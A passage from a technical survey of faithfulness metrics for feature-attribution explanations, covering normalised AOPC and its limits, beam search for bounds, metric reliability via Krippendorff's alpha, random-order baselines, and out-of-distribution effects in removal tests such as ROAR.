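| f₄, lowest | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.650 |

In f₃ every feature has a substitute, so the first removal never changes the output, whereas in f₄ a single removal disables a whole pair. As a result, the worst order on f₄ has a higher comprehensiveness (0.650) than the best order on f₃ (0.600). Anyone comparing the two models by comprehensiveness would conclude that f₄ has the more faithful explanations, whatever the explanations were.

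### The normalised score

Normalized AOPC, or NAOPC, rescales the score by the two limits:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC).

This is the version in the paper's algorithm. The equation in the text subtracts the highest AOPC in the numerator instead, which would lower every score by exactly 1 and give perfect comprehensiveness a score of 0. The paper's results are positive, so they evidently come from the algorithm.

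The correct attributions for f₁ and f₂ now both get 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, the best possible values. The faulty attribution for f₂ gets (0.775 − 0.35)/0.55 = 0.77, so it no longer beats the correct one for f₁.

The formula is undefined when the two limits are equal. This happens in a linear model with four equal weights, where every order has the same AOPC. When the limits are close but not equal, small differences in AOPC become large differences in NAOPC.

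When features interact, a perfect score in both directions may be impossible. The best order for f₃ starts with features 1 and 2. Its reverse starts with features 3 and 4 and has an AOPC of 0.40, whereas perfect sufficiency requires 0.325. No ranking reaches both limits on either f₃ or f₄.

Even after normalising, the score of a random ranking also depends on the model. Averaged over all orders, the NAOPC is 0.50 for any additive model, 0.33 for f₃ and 0.67 for f₄, so an attribution with no information scores twice as high on f₄ as on f₃ on average. The Shapley values are the same for both models (0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15). The ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, which agrees with them, scores 1.00 on f₃ but only 0.73 on f₄, barely above chance. A normalised score in the middle of the range is still hard to compare between models unless the tester also reports the score for random orders, which takes little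 computation. Edin and colleagues did not include a random order among the attributions they tested.

### When normalising can change a ranking

For one model and one input, normalising cannot change which of two attributions scores higher. Write H and L for the highest and lowest AOPC. Then

NAOPC(r) − NAOPC(s) = [AOPC(r) − AOPC(s)] / (H − L)

for any two orders r and s. The denominator is positive and doesn't depend on either order, so the two differences have the same sign. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* relies on the same property when it rewrites existing metrics in a common form. It allows any positive rescaling and any shift that depend on the model and the input but not on the explanation, because these leave every ranking of explanations as it was.

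Papers report averages over many inputs, however, and each input has its own H and L. Here is an invented case with two attribution methods, U and V, on one model:

| Score | Input 1 (limits 0.1 and 0.9) | Input 2 (limits 0.1 and 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, AOPC | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| V, AOPC | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| U, NAOPC | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| V, NAOPC | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

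U does better on the raw average and V on the normalised one, because dividing by H − L gives a difference of 0.01 in AOPC eight times as much weight on input 2 as on input 1. Neither average is obviously right. The raw average gives more weight to inputs where the order of removal makes a large difference to the output, while the normalised average puts every input on the same scale from 0 to 1, including those where the order hardly matters.

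Normalising can reverse the ranking of two models' attributions even on a single input, because each model has its own best and worst possible scores. This happens with the perfect attribution for f₁ and the faulty one for f₂.

### Finding the limits

The exact version of NAOPC scores all N! orders of the N features, which is about 479 million orders for 12 features. Edin and colleagues say it takes N! runs of the model, and they used it only on texts with up to 12 features.

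The search doesn't need that many runs, because the output depends only on which features the tester has masked, not on their order. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets, which take one run each, and twenty features would take about a million runs. The best running total for a subset is its own drop plus the best total among the subsets with one feature fewer, so a program can work up to the full set without listing the orders.

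For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps only a fixed number B of promising orders at a time:

1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend every order in the beam by each feature it does not yet contain. Mask the features in the extended order, record the drop in output, and add it to that order's running total.
3. Keep the B orders with the highest totals and discard the rest.
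4. Repeat until the orders contain all N features, then divide the best total by N.

A second search keeps the lowest totals to find the lower limit. Together the two searches run the model about B·N² times, or 50,000 times for a beam of B = 5 and a text of N = 100 words. An ordinary AOPC runs it 100 times. With BERT on one A100 graphics card, a text of 100 features took about a minute and a text of 512 tokens took about ten. The tester can reuse the limits for every attribution method on the same model and text.

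Beam search can miss the best order if features matter only in combination. In f₃, no single removal has any effect, so all four features tie at the first step. A beam of 1 might keep feature 3. The next step then picks feature 4, for a drop of 0.3, and the search ends with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. With that upper limit and the correct lower limit, the correct ranking would get a NAOPC of 3.67. A beam of 3 always keeps feature 1 or feature 2 and finds the true upper limit.

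Something similar may have happened with news articles. In the first version of the paper, from August 2024, Edin and colleagues assumed that a beam of 5 was enough because the results hardly changed between 5 and 50, but warned that this assumption "could be false". The version published in 2025 added AG-News, where the limits became stable only with a beam of about 1,000. They suspect that some words in these texts have an effect only when they are masked together, but have not tested this. The algorithm also wastes part of the beam by keeping different orders of the same masked words as separate entries, although only the order with the highest total can still lead to the best result.

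With the wider beam, even short texts need many runs. The median AG-News text has 37 words, so a beam of 1,000 takes about 1.4 million runs, slightly more than a 512-token text takes with a beam of 5. Edin and colleagues recommend starting with a beam of 1 and doubling it until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. For AG-News, stopping at a beam of 50 would have left the limits wrong.

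### What changed in real language models

The experiments used five datasets: reviews from Yelp, IMDB and SST2, news texts from AG-News, and sentence pairs from SNLI. The twelve models were versions of BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each trained on one of the datasets, and the largest had 124 million parameters. The eight attribution methods were attention, input × gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), occlusion (which masks one word at a time) and DecompX (which tracks each word's contribution through all parts of the network).

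Edin and colleagues first calculated the exact limits for six sentiment models on 339 Yelp reviews with a median length of five words. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. The example of an AOPC of 0.25 in the first section uses these two limits.

Normalising changed the ranking of combinations of model and attribution method. On the short Yelp reviews, one combination's comprehensiveness rose from 0.51 to 0.84, overtaking another's, which rose from 0.61 to 0.69. On AG-News, two combinations had the same raw score of 0.58 but normalised scores of 0.85 and 0.95.

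To summarise the changes, Edin and colleagues calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the raw and normalised rankings. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and falls with every pair that changes places. They calculated it separately for rankings of models and rankings of attribution methods, using the longer texts from each dataset:

| Dataset | Models, comp. | Models, suff. | Methods, comp. | Methods, suff. |
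|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

According to the paper's summary, normalising changes the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods on every dataset. The table mostly supports this, but on SNLI sufficiency the models kept exactly the same order while some methods changed places, and on SST2 comprehensiveness the two correlations are almost equal. SNLI and AG-News had only three models each, so swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33, which makes the averages for these datasets coarse.

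Normalising changed the order of some methods within a model, although Edin and colleagues write that it "did not alter" the ranking. If no methods had changed places, the last two columns would all be 1.00, but they include correlations of 0.81 and 0.83. The changes are small for most datasets. They can occur because the scores are averaged over inputs with different limits. Two methods with nearly equal AOPCs on one model could therefore swap places after normalising.

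The effect was larger for short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that a model ignores most words in a long text, which pushes the limits towards 0 and 1. The toy models behave the same way. If f₁ and f₂ each received 96 extra features with no influence, their best comprehensiveness would rise from 0.75 and 0.90 to 0.990 and 0.996, and their best sufficiency would be 0.020 and 0.014. Their raw scores would be almost comparable. The raw scores of real models were less comparable, since normalising moved many of them by 0.1 or more on reviews with a median length of 52 words.

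Some models still had much lower scores than others after normalising. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on the IMDB-trained BERT model and 0.44 on the IMDB-trained RoBERTa model. The raw scores were 0.63 and 0.29, so normalising reduced the gap only from 0.34 to 0.31. Edin and colleagues think that attribution methods treat features as more independent than they are in this RoBERTa model, and say that this needs further research. Chance level could also contribute. If many words can substitute for each other in the RoBERTa model, as in f₃, a random order would also have a low normalised score.

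### Eleven earlier studies

If the limits differ between models, a higher AOPC on one model doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies from leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPCs across models, and they warn that the findings may be misleading. The studies belong to four lines of research:

- Five try to make models easier to explain by training them differently, for example to resist adversarial inputs. They are by Chen and Ji (2020), Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), Bhalla and colleagues (2023), Dongfang Li and colleagues (2023), and Xie and colleagues (2024).
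- Two, by Liu and colleagues (2022) and Resck and colleagues (2024), train models to produce explanations.
- One, by Sekhon and colleagues (2023), proposes a model architecture that is meant to explain itself.
- Three examine attribution methods in different settings, such as on data unlike the training data. They are by Hase and colleagues (2021), Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), and Nielsen and colleagues (2023).

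The conclusion most at risk is that a new training method or architecture makes explanations more faithful. The change might instead have made the model rely on fewer words, as f₂ does compared with f₁, which raises comprehensiveness even if the attributions are no better.

However, Edin and colleagues did not repeat any of the eleven studies, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change. The risk seems to depend on the metric. On the longer sentiment texts, the ranking of models by comprehensiveness mostly stayed the same (correlations of 0.87 to 0.93), while the ranking by sufficiency often changed (0.43 to 0.72). The warning also doesn't apply to results that compare attribution methods on a single model.

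They suspect the same problem affects metrics that count how many features must be removed before the prediction flips. Suppose the prediction in the toy models flips when the output falls below 0.5. With perfect attributions, f₁'s prediction flips after two removals and f₂'s after only one.

### A cheaper reference point

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) had already found that the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of passages people had marked as evidence varied greatly between models. In five of six datasets, the marked passages were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, than for logistic regression or a random forest.

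Their remedy is to divide the score by the "null difference", the drop in the predicted class's probability when the model receives an empty text. Zhao and Aletras's soft metrics use the same formulas, but this version removes or keeps the whole rationale and limits the results to between 0 and 1. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) also adopted this normalisation.

Dividing by the null difference corrects for what a model predicts without evidence. One of Carton and colleagues' models detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicted "no attack" for an empty text. A harmless comment in which people had marked almost nothing therefore had a sufficiency of 0.971 on their scale, where 1 is best. After normalising, such rationales were barely more informative than an empty text. Normalising also removed most of the difference in comprehensiveness between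 the "supports" and "refutes" classes of FEVER. It did not remove the differences between classes in movie reviews and reading comprehension, so those had some other cause.

This approach needs only one extra run of the model, but it doesn't solve the problem that Edin and colleagues describe. All four toy models output 1 for the full input and 0 for the empty one, so the null difference is 1 and every score stays the same. The approach adjusts for how far the output can fall in total, while NAOPC also adjusts for how early it can fall.

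Some recent work uses neither method. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) measures the drop in the logarithm of the answer's probability and averages it over the top one to five tokens, or the top 1% to 5% of tokens in longer texts. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.09 then counts as 2.3 and a fall to 0.0009 as 6.9, so the score has no fixed maximum. It can still rank explanations of a single answer, but a score of 3 is hard to interpret on its own.

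### What the limits depend on

Edin and colleagues removed words by replacing them with the mask token, both to calculate AOPCs and to find their lower and upper limits. A different replacement would change the model's outputs, and so the limits. An NAOPC of 0.8 therefore means that the AOPC is 80% of the way from the lower limit to the upper limit when words are replaced with the mask token.

GPT-2 has no mask token, so the researchers replaced words with the token that marks the end of a text. On SNLI, GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency were both roughly 0.6 after normalising, although a good attribution should have high comprehensiveness and sufficiency near 0. The researchers think that end-of-text tokens in the middle of a sentence confuse the model even when they replace unimportant words. If so, normalising can't help, because the limits come from the same confused outputs.

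The search for limits may also be more exposed to odd model behaviour than an ordinary AOPC, which follows only one order. The search tries thousands of masked texts and keeps those on which the output falls fastest. The model may mishandle some of these texts for reasons unrelated to what it used in the original.

Suppose f₁ has a fault that makes its output drop to 0 whenever features 1 and 3, the two it uses least, are both missing. Removing them first now gives drops of 0.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, which raises the upper limit from 0.75 to 0.80. The lower limit rises from 0.50 to 0.575. The ranking by weight still has an AOPC of 0.75, but its NAOPC falls from 1 to 0.78.

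The fault plays no part in the original prediction, which the model makes with all four features present. An explanation of that prediction therefore need not reflect the fault, though one could argue that it should because the fault belongs to the model. Two models' NAOPCs can differ simply because the models handle masked text differently. Edin and colleagues mention the criticism that masked inputs may be unlike the training data, but they did not test how much this affects the limits.

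## Do the metrics agree with themselves and with each other?

A normalised score is still of little use if the metric ranks attribution methods one way on one image and the opposite way on the next. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) checked for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using tools from psychological testing. Psychologists have a similar problem because they can't look up a person's true intelligence, so they distinguish validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure) from reliability (whether it gives consistent results). Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it, so researchers can fault an inconsistent metric without knowing the correct importance scores.

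Tomsett and colleagues used one small network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They computed five maps for each of the 10,000 test images. Four were attributions: sensitivity analysis, gradient × input, SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers much as LRP does but gives no negative scores. The fifth came from an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image without using the network. Edge maps often look like attributions, but a good metric should rank them last.

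They evaluated the maps with AOPC, removing up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one at a time, in both most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first order. They also used Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's correlation between pixels' attribution scores and the output changes from removing them, estimated from 100 random pixels. They replaced removed pixels with either the dataset's mean colour or random colours.

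### Images as raters

Tomsett and colleagues treat each image as a rater who ranks the five maps. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the raters agree:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random rankings give 0 on average. A negative value means that the raters disagree systematically.

Suppose a metric ranks three maps on each of four images. It ranks them 1, 2, 3 on three images and swaps the first two maps on the fourth. The disagreement for each map is the average squared difference between two of its ranks, which is 0.5 for the first map, 0.5 for the second and 0 for the third. The mean of these values, Dₒ, is 0.33. The average squared difference between any two of the twelve ranks, regardless of map, is 1.45. Alpha is 1 − 0.33/1.45, or 0.77.

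With many images and no ties, alpha calculated this way is almost exactly the average rank correlation between two images. These are some of the values that Tomsett and colleagues found:

| Metric | Five maps, mean colour | Five maps, random colours | No edge detector, mean colour | No edge detector, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
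| Most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often consider alpha values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value here is 0.48. That value is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low fairly consistently when the most relevant pixels were removed first. Without the edge detector, the highest value is 0.37. Alpha therefore depends on which methods are compared, and including an obviously bad method can raise it.

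The threshold of 0.65 is also stricter than it seems. With only two methods, alpha is about (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which one of them wins. An alpha of 0.48 then means that one method wins on 85% of images, and 0.13 means 68%. To reach 0.65, it would have to win on 90%.

### A reliable average and a reliable verdict

Low agreement between single images doesn't make the average over a dataset unreliable. Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate how much averaging helps. If the rankings from two single images have an average correlation of r, the average rankings from two separate sets of k images have a correlation of about

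k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

For r = 0.13, this gives 0.60 with 10 images, 0.94 with 100 and 0.999 with 10,000. A benchmark with thousands of images can therefore produce nearly the same ranking of methods every time, even though the ranking on any one image is close to chance. Tomsett and colleagues observed both very narrow confidence intervals around the average AOPCs and wide variation in the scores of individual images.

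The low alphas are therefore a reason not to assume that the method with the best average also gives the best explanation of a particular prediction. This matters to the physician in the first section, who needs to know whether the explanation for one patient is faithful. The low alphas don't imply that sampling noise makes the averages unreliable, but averaging can't remove an error that affects all the images in the same way, and the edge detector's results suggest such an error.

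### Why the two directions disagreed

When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input or SHAP did best, depending on the replacement colour, and the edge detector, which ignores the network, did badly. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and gradient × input came last.

This near-reversal could not happen with an additive model and a full-length curve, because the two AOPCs would then add up to a constant. It must come from interactions between pixels, stopping after 100 of the 1,024 pixels, or both.

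Stopping removal early can by itself make the two removal orders disagree about which attribution is better. Suppose an additive model has four features that contribute 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and removal stops after one feature. Attribution S ranks the features 1, 2, 4, 3, and attribution T ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4. When the most relevant feature is removed first, S scores better, with a drop of 0.5 against 0.3. When the least relevant is removed first, T scores better, with a drop of 0 against 0.2. This happens because S gets the top of the ranking right and T gets the bottom right. If all four features are removed, S and T tie in both orders, with an average drop of 0.775 for most relevant first and 0.475 for least relevant first.

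Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations, both about how the network responds to altered pixels. The first is that edge-like maps give low scores to large blocks of plain colour, and replacing those blocks with the mean colour removes little that the network uses. The choice of replacement colour therefore matters here too.

Their second explanation concerns the negative scores that gradient × input and SHAP both produce. Because of these scores, removing the lowest-ranked features should at first raise the output, as with LRP. But the network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its output had almost no room to rise on those.

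Suppose the probability is a logistic function of a sum, and one pixel contributes −2 to the sum. If the sum is 1, removing the pixel raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.95. If the sum is 6, the probability rises by only 0.002, and even a slight disruption from the altered pixels could outweigh that. The experiment is consistent with this. Over all the images, the two methods with negative scores did worse than a random order in this direction, but they did better than random on the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8.

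However, negative scores are probably not the whole explanation. If SHAP came third and did worse than random, sensitivity analysis must have come fourth and also done worse than random, even though it has no negative scores. Removing the pixels with the smallest absolute scores first would avoid the problem of negative scores, but that test is not order-based.

Tomsett and colleagues also calculated how the metrics correlate across images, separately for each kind of map. With mean colour, the correlation between the two AOPCs ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. They take the generally low and variable correlations between metrics as a sign that the metrics measure different things. But a higher AOPC is better in one direction and worse in the other. Unless they reversed the sign of one AOPC, which they do not mention, the high correlation for SHAP is more worrying than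 the low ones, because it means that SHAP maps which did well in one direction tended to do badly in the other.

A likely reason is that the network's output is fragile on some images and drops no matter which pixels are removed. The maps for frogs fit this pattern, generally scoring better than those for other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first and worse when the least relevant were removed first. Even with an additive model, where both directions rank the methods identically on every image, both AOPCs tend to be higher on images where the output has further to fall. To tell whether two metrics agree about methods, one has to compare how they rank the methods within each image.

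Tomsett and colleagues say their results illustrate that metrics can be unreliable, but that these results do not apply to every model. They recommend that readers run the same checks on their own models and data.

### Can agreement be raised?

Larger tests produced both higher and lower values of alpha. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) compared twelve attribution methods on five image collections, using a ResNet-50 network, eight metrics and 100 to 200 images per collection. On photographs of cars, three of the metrics had alphas of 0.07, 0.53 and 0.61.

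They tried to raise alpha by changing the network's training in three ways: adding images with masks like those the metrics use, adding adversarial images (altered slightly to mislead the network), and using a loss function that discourages overconfidence. All three together raised alpha by an average of 0.083 across collections and metrics. Adversarial images alone lowered it by 0.013. Masked images combined with the new loss function raised alpha for cars from 0.07 to 0.36, but lowered the other two alphas to 0.42 and 0.50.

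Gomez and Mouchère also estimated what share of the images a benchmark needs for the same method to rank first with 95% probability. With masked images and the new loss function, the share fell from 47% to 29% for Grad-CAM and its relatives. For methods that alter the input, it rose from 70% to 76%, even though their alpha rose by 0.11. Alpha measures agreement on the whole ranking, which can improve even as the top methods become harder to separate.

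Retraining can help researchers compare attribution methods, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to explain a model already in use, because the retrained network is a different model and may rely on different features.

A metric can also have a high alpha without removing any features. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four images in a mosaic, two of them from the class being explained. They then measured what share of a map's positive score fell on those two, so their metric depends on the sizes of the scores. With ResNet-50, its alpha reached 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for ImageNet as a whole. With an older network, VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. High agreement between images doesn't rule out a failure that Fresz and colleagues point out, in which a map with all its importance on a single pixel could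 get a perfect score and tell the user nothing useful.

### Whether different metrics pick the same winner

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* opens with four attributions for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranks word omission (which removes one word at a time) first and LIME last. Ranking by the share of words one has to remove to change the predicted label swaps those two. Both metrics put integrated gradients second.

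Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) looked for such conflicts on tabular data in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*. They combined three attribution methods with four choices of reference data each, added random scores, and ranked the results on five datasets with three metrics:

- The prediction gap measures how much the output changes when one disturbs the top k features.
- The ablation score is the area under a curve of the model's performance as one disturbs the features in ranked order.
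- The bottleneck distance compares the shape of a whole set of explanations with the shapes of the other sets. The set closest to the others wins.

The first test of the metrics used a logistic regression model, for which the correct explanations are known. Each step shuffled a larger share of these explanations between inputs, which made the set less faithful. Only the ablation score got steadily worse. The bottleneck distance barely changed until more than half of the explanations had been shuffled, and the prediction gap did not follow the expected order.

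The ablation score and the prediction gap gave the same top three explanations, in the same order, on all five datasets that Barr and colleagues tested, although they conclude that the metrics show "little consensus". These two metrics, which both disturb features, did disagree further down the ranking, so the amount of disagreement depends on whether one needs only the best explanation or the whole order. The bottleneck distance usually ranked other explanations highest, but it measures how typical an explanation is, and a typical explanation need not be faithful. As Barr and colleagues acknowledge, if most of the candidates are poor, the one it ranks highest will probably be poor too.

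Which method scores best can also depend on the cut-off k. In one test on spam emails with 57 features, one version of integrated gradients scored best on the prediction gap for k up to 11, a second for k from 12 to 41, and a third for larger k.

Most attribution methods also have settings, and metrics can disagree about those as well. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, examined this with a matrix that has one column for each output class. Each column contains the map for that class, divided by the sum of its scores. The matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, describe how strongly it amplifies different combinations of outputs. A small σ₁ means that the maps contain little noise, which Maess and colleagues call stability. A large √(Σσᵢ²) allows the maps for different classes to differ, which they call sensitivity.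 Their combined score is

SSM = √(Σσᵢ²) / σ₁.

They compared it with pixel flipping and with the entropy of a map's scores. These are the settings that each metric rated best, using 100 images from each dataset:

| Metric | ImageNet, LRP | ImageNet, SmoothGrad | MNIST, LRP | MNIST, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Pixel flipping | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Entropy | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

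For LRP, the setting controls how much extra weight positive contributions get. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and its setting is the amount of noise. Intermediate LRP settings scored best on all three metrics, but the best value differs between metrics by a factor of up to 7.5. On ImageNet, 0.3 scored best on pixel flipping, yet Maess and colleagues use that setting as an example of one whose maps no longer distinguish well between classes. The two results are compatible because pixel flipping tests the map for one class at a time, so a map that would be the same for every class isn't penalized if it is right for the class being tested.

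SSM also has a weakness. Its minimum is 1, and SmoothGrad's best result on MNIST was 1.00, so either the maps for all ten digits were almost identical or one column was so large that the others barely affected SSM. The second can happen if a map's positive and negative scores nearly cancel, because dividing by their sum then inflates the column.

### Telling real scores from random ones

Disagreement alone doesn't show which metric is wrong. Diagnosticity, the measure from *A Comparative Study* that Zhao and Aletras used for soft erasure, addresses this with the share of pairs in which a metric rates a real attribution as more faithful than random scores. This assumes the real attribution is nearly always more faithful. If the assumption fails in at most 5% of pairs, the measured share is off by at most five percentage points.

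The study used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a small convolutional network. The last column gives the average number of model runs needed per explanation.

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
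| Share of words needed to change the label | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Label change after removing the top word | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Monotonicity and correlation compare the sizes of the scores with the model's output as one adds or removes words. They took about 17 times as many model runs as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which use only the order of the scores, and did no better on average.

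Even comprehensiveness failed to favour the real attribution in about a quarter of the pairs, though some of those attributions may have been poor. It can still tell a real method from random scores over thousands of texts, but its result on a single text is weak evidence. Random scores are also easy to beat, so a metric with high diagnosticity might still be bad at comparing two good attributions.

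### A random order as the reference

A random order can also serve as a reference for the metric's scores. Tomsett and colleagues scored 100 random orders on every image and plotted each method's AOPC relative to the average AOPC of those orders. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) included random attribution scores in a comparison on ten datasets of tables, text and images, with 100 inputs from each. Two established methods, SHAP and MAPLE, failed to beat the random scores on insertion. MAPLE fits a simple model to similar training examples.

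| Scores | Deletion, average (lower is better) | Insertion, average (higher is better) | Deletion, MNIST | Insertion, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.525 | 0.546 | 0.478 | 0.479 |
| MAPLE | 0.567 | 0.580 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| Random | 0.571 | 0.584 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Li and Ting say that MAPLE and SHAP both fail the sanity check. The evidence against MAPLE is weak, because the method beat random scores on insertion in six of the ten datasets, and its average would be above random without one dataset about rice grains. SHAP did worse than random on eight of the ten.

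Yet SHAP did better than random on deletion, both on average and on MNIST. If the model were additive and both tests used the same replacement values, the deletion and insertion areas would add up to the same total for every order. On MNIST, the total is 0.96 for SHAP and 1.28 for random scores. In both tests, the classifier's output was lower on images altered in SHAP's order than on images altered in random order. A lower output is better for deletion and worse for insertion, so SHAP's good deletion score may partly reflect how the classifier handles those altered images. Without the random row, someone reading only the deletion column would probably have concluded that SHAP's ranking was good.

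Some studies also test whether the gap between the attribution's order and a random order could be due to chance. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) does this for a network that predicts grocery sales. It draws 30 series at random from 174,685, each covering one product in one shop, and measures how much faster the forecast changes in the attribution's order than in a random order. The average gap was 0.217 for deletion (p = 0.00003) and 0.271 for insertion (p = 0.003), and four other random seeds gave similar results.

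It is not entirely clear which scores the test used. Kechyn proposes a method that scores groups of inputs, such as recent trend or promotions, but the test ranks individual input positions and depends on a random sample that SHAP needs. The result may therefore apply to SHAP rather than the proposed method.

The p-values are for the average gap, but the gap varied widely between series, with a standard deviation of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the attribution's order did worse than a random order on about 18% of series for deletion and 27% for insertion. Kechyn warns that the significant average does not mean every series is explained equally well. A larger sample would lower the p-values without improving any explanation. With 10,000 series and the same spread, an average deletion gap of only 0.005 would be statistically significant.

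## Removing features without confusing the model

In Li and Ting's comparison, SHAP's order gave low outputs on both deletion and insertion, which suggests that the classifier was reacting partly to how the altered inputs looked. Every removal test has this problem. If the output drops when the tester blacks out part of an image, the tester can't tell from the drop alone whether the model lost evidence it was using or mishandled an image unlike anything in its training data (an out-of-distribution input).

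Gomez and colleagues examined how far altered images depart from normal ones. They masked 100 bird photographs step by step and plotted a network's internal representations of them on a two-dimensional map, along with those of 500 untouched test images. Once 40% of an image was masked, its representation was well away from those of the untouched images. The partly blurred images from the insertion test also moved away, but not as far. Such maps distort distances, and an unusual representation doesn't prove that the network's output is wrong, so the plot shows only that the outputs may be wrong, not by how much.

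The problem also affects attribution methods that alter the input, such as LIME and RISE. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey still lists it among the common failure modes of attribution.

### A random order that beats Grad-CAM

A more direct test is to add a random order to pixel flipping. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) did this with six attribution methods on ImageNet validation images. At first, removing random pixels lowered the class score faster than removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, even though a random order contains no information about the model and should do worst. The advantage shrank as more pixels were removed.

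The pattern of removed pixels seems to matter. Gradients, deconvolution and guided backpropagation always did better than the other three methods. Their top-ranked pixels are scattered across the image, as random pixels are, so removing them disturbs the texture of the whole image. The other three methods, including Grad-CAM, select adjacent pixels, and removing a patch leaves everything around it intact.

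To separate the effect of the removal pattern from that of the lost information, Wang and Wang took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of 50,176 in an image, and removed them in random order. The score fell faster than when pixels were removed in Grad-CAM's own order or in a fully random one. The difference from Grad-CAM's order was largest about halfway through and disappeared at the end, when the same pixels had been removed in both cases. Wang and Wang conclude that isolated pixels and lost information both contribute to the drop, although they could not vary one without slightly changing the other.

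This result is a problem for an order-based metric, because the mixed order scores better even though it discards Grad-CAM's ranking within the selected region. Unless that part of the ranking was worse than chance, the improvement came from the change in removal pattern.

### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*: train a new model on images with the same kind of damage, so that the damage is no longer unfamiliar. They call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

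1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower is better.

The experiments used ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet (1.28 million training images), Food-101 (75,750 photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (47,386 photographs of birds), with results averaged over five training runs per setting.

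Randomly removing 90% of the pixels reduced the original ImageNet network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained enough information to classify most of the images, and most of the original drop occurred because the network had not been trained on images like these.

The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks in per cent. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from each noisy copy before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores instead of their average. All three ensemble methods in the table build on guided backpropagation. For the last column, Hooker and colleagues kept only the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, so higher is better there.

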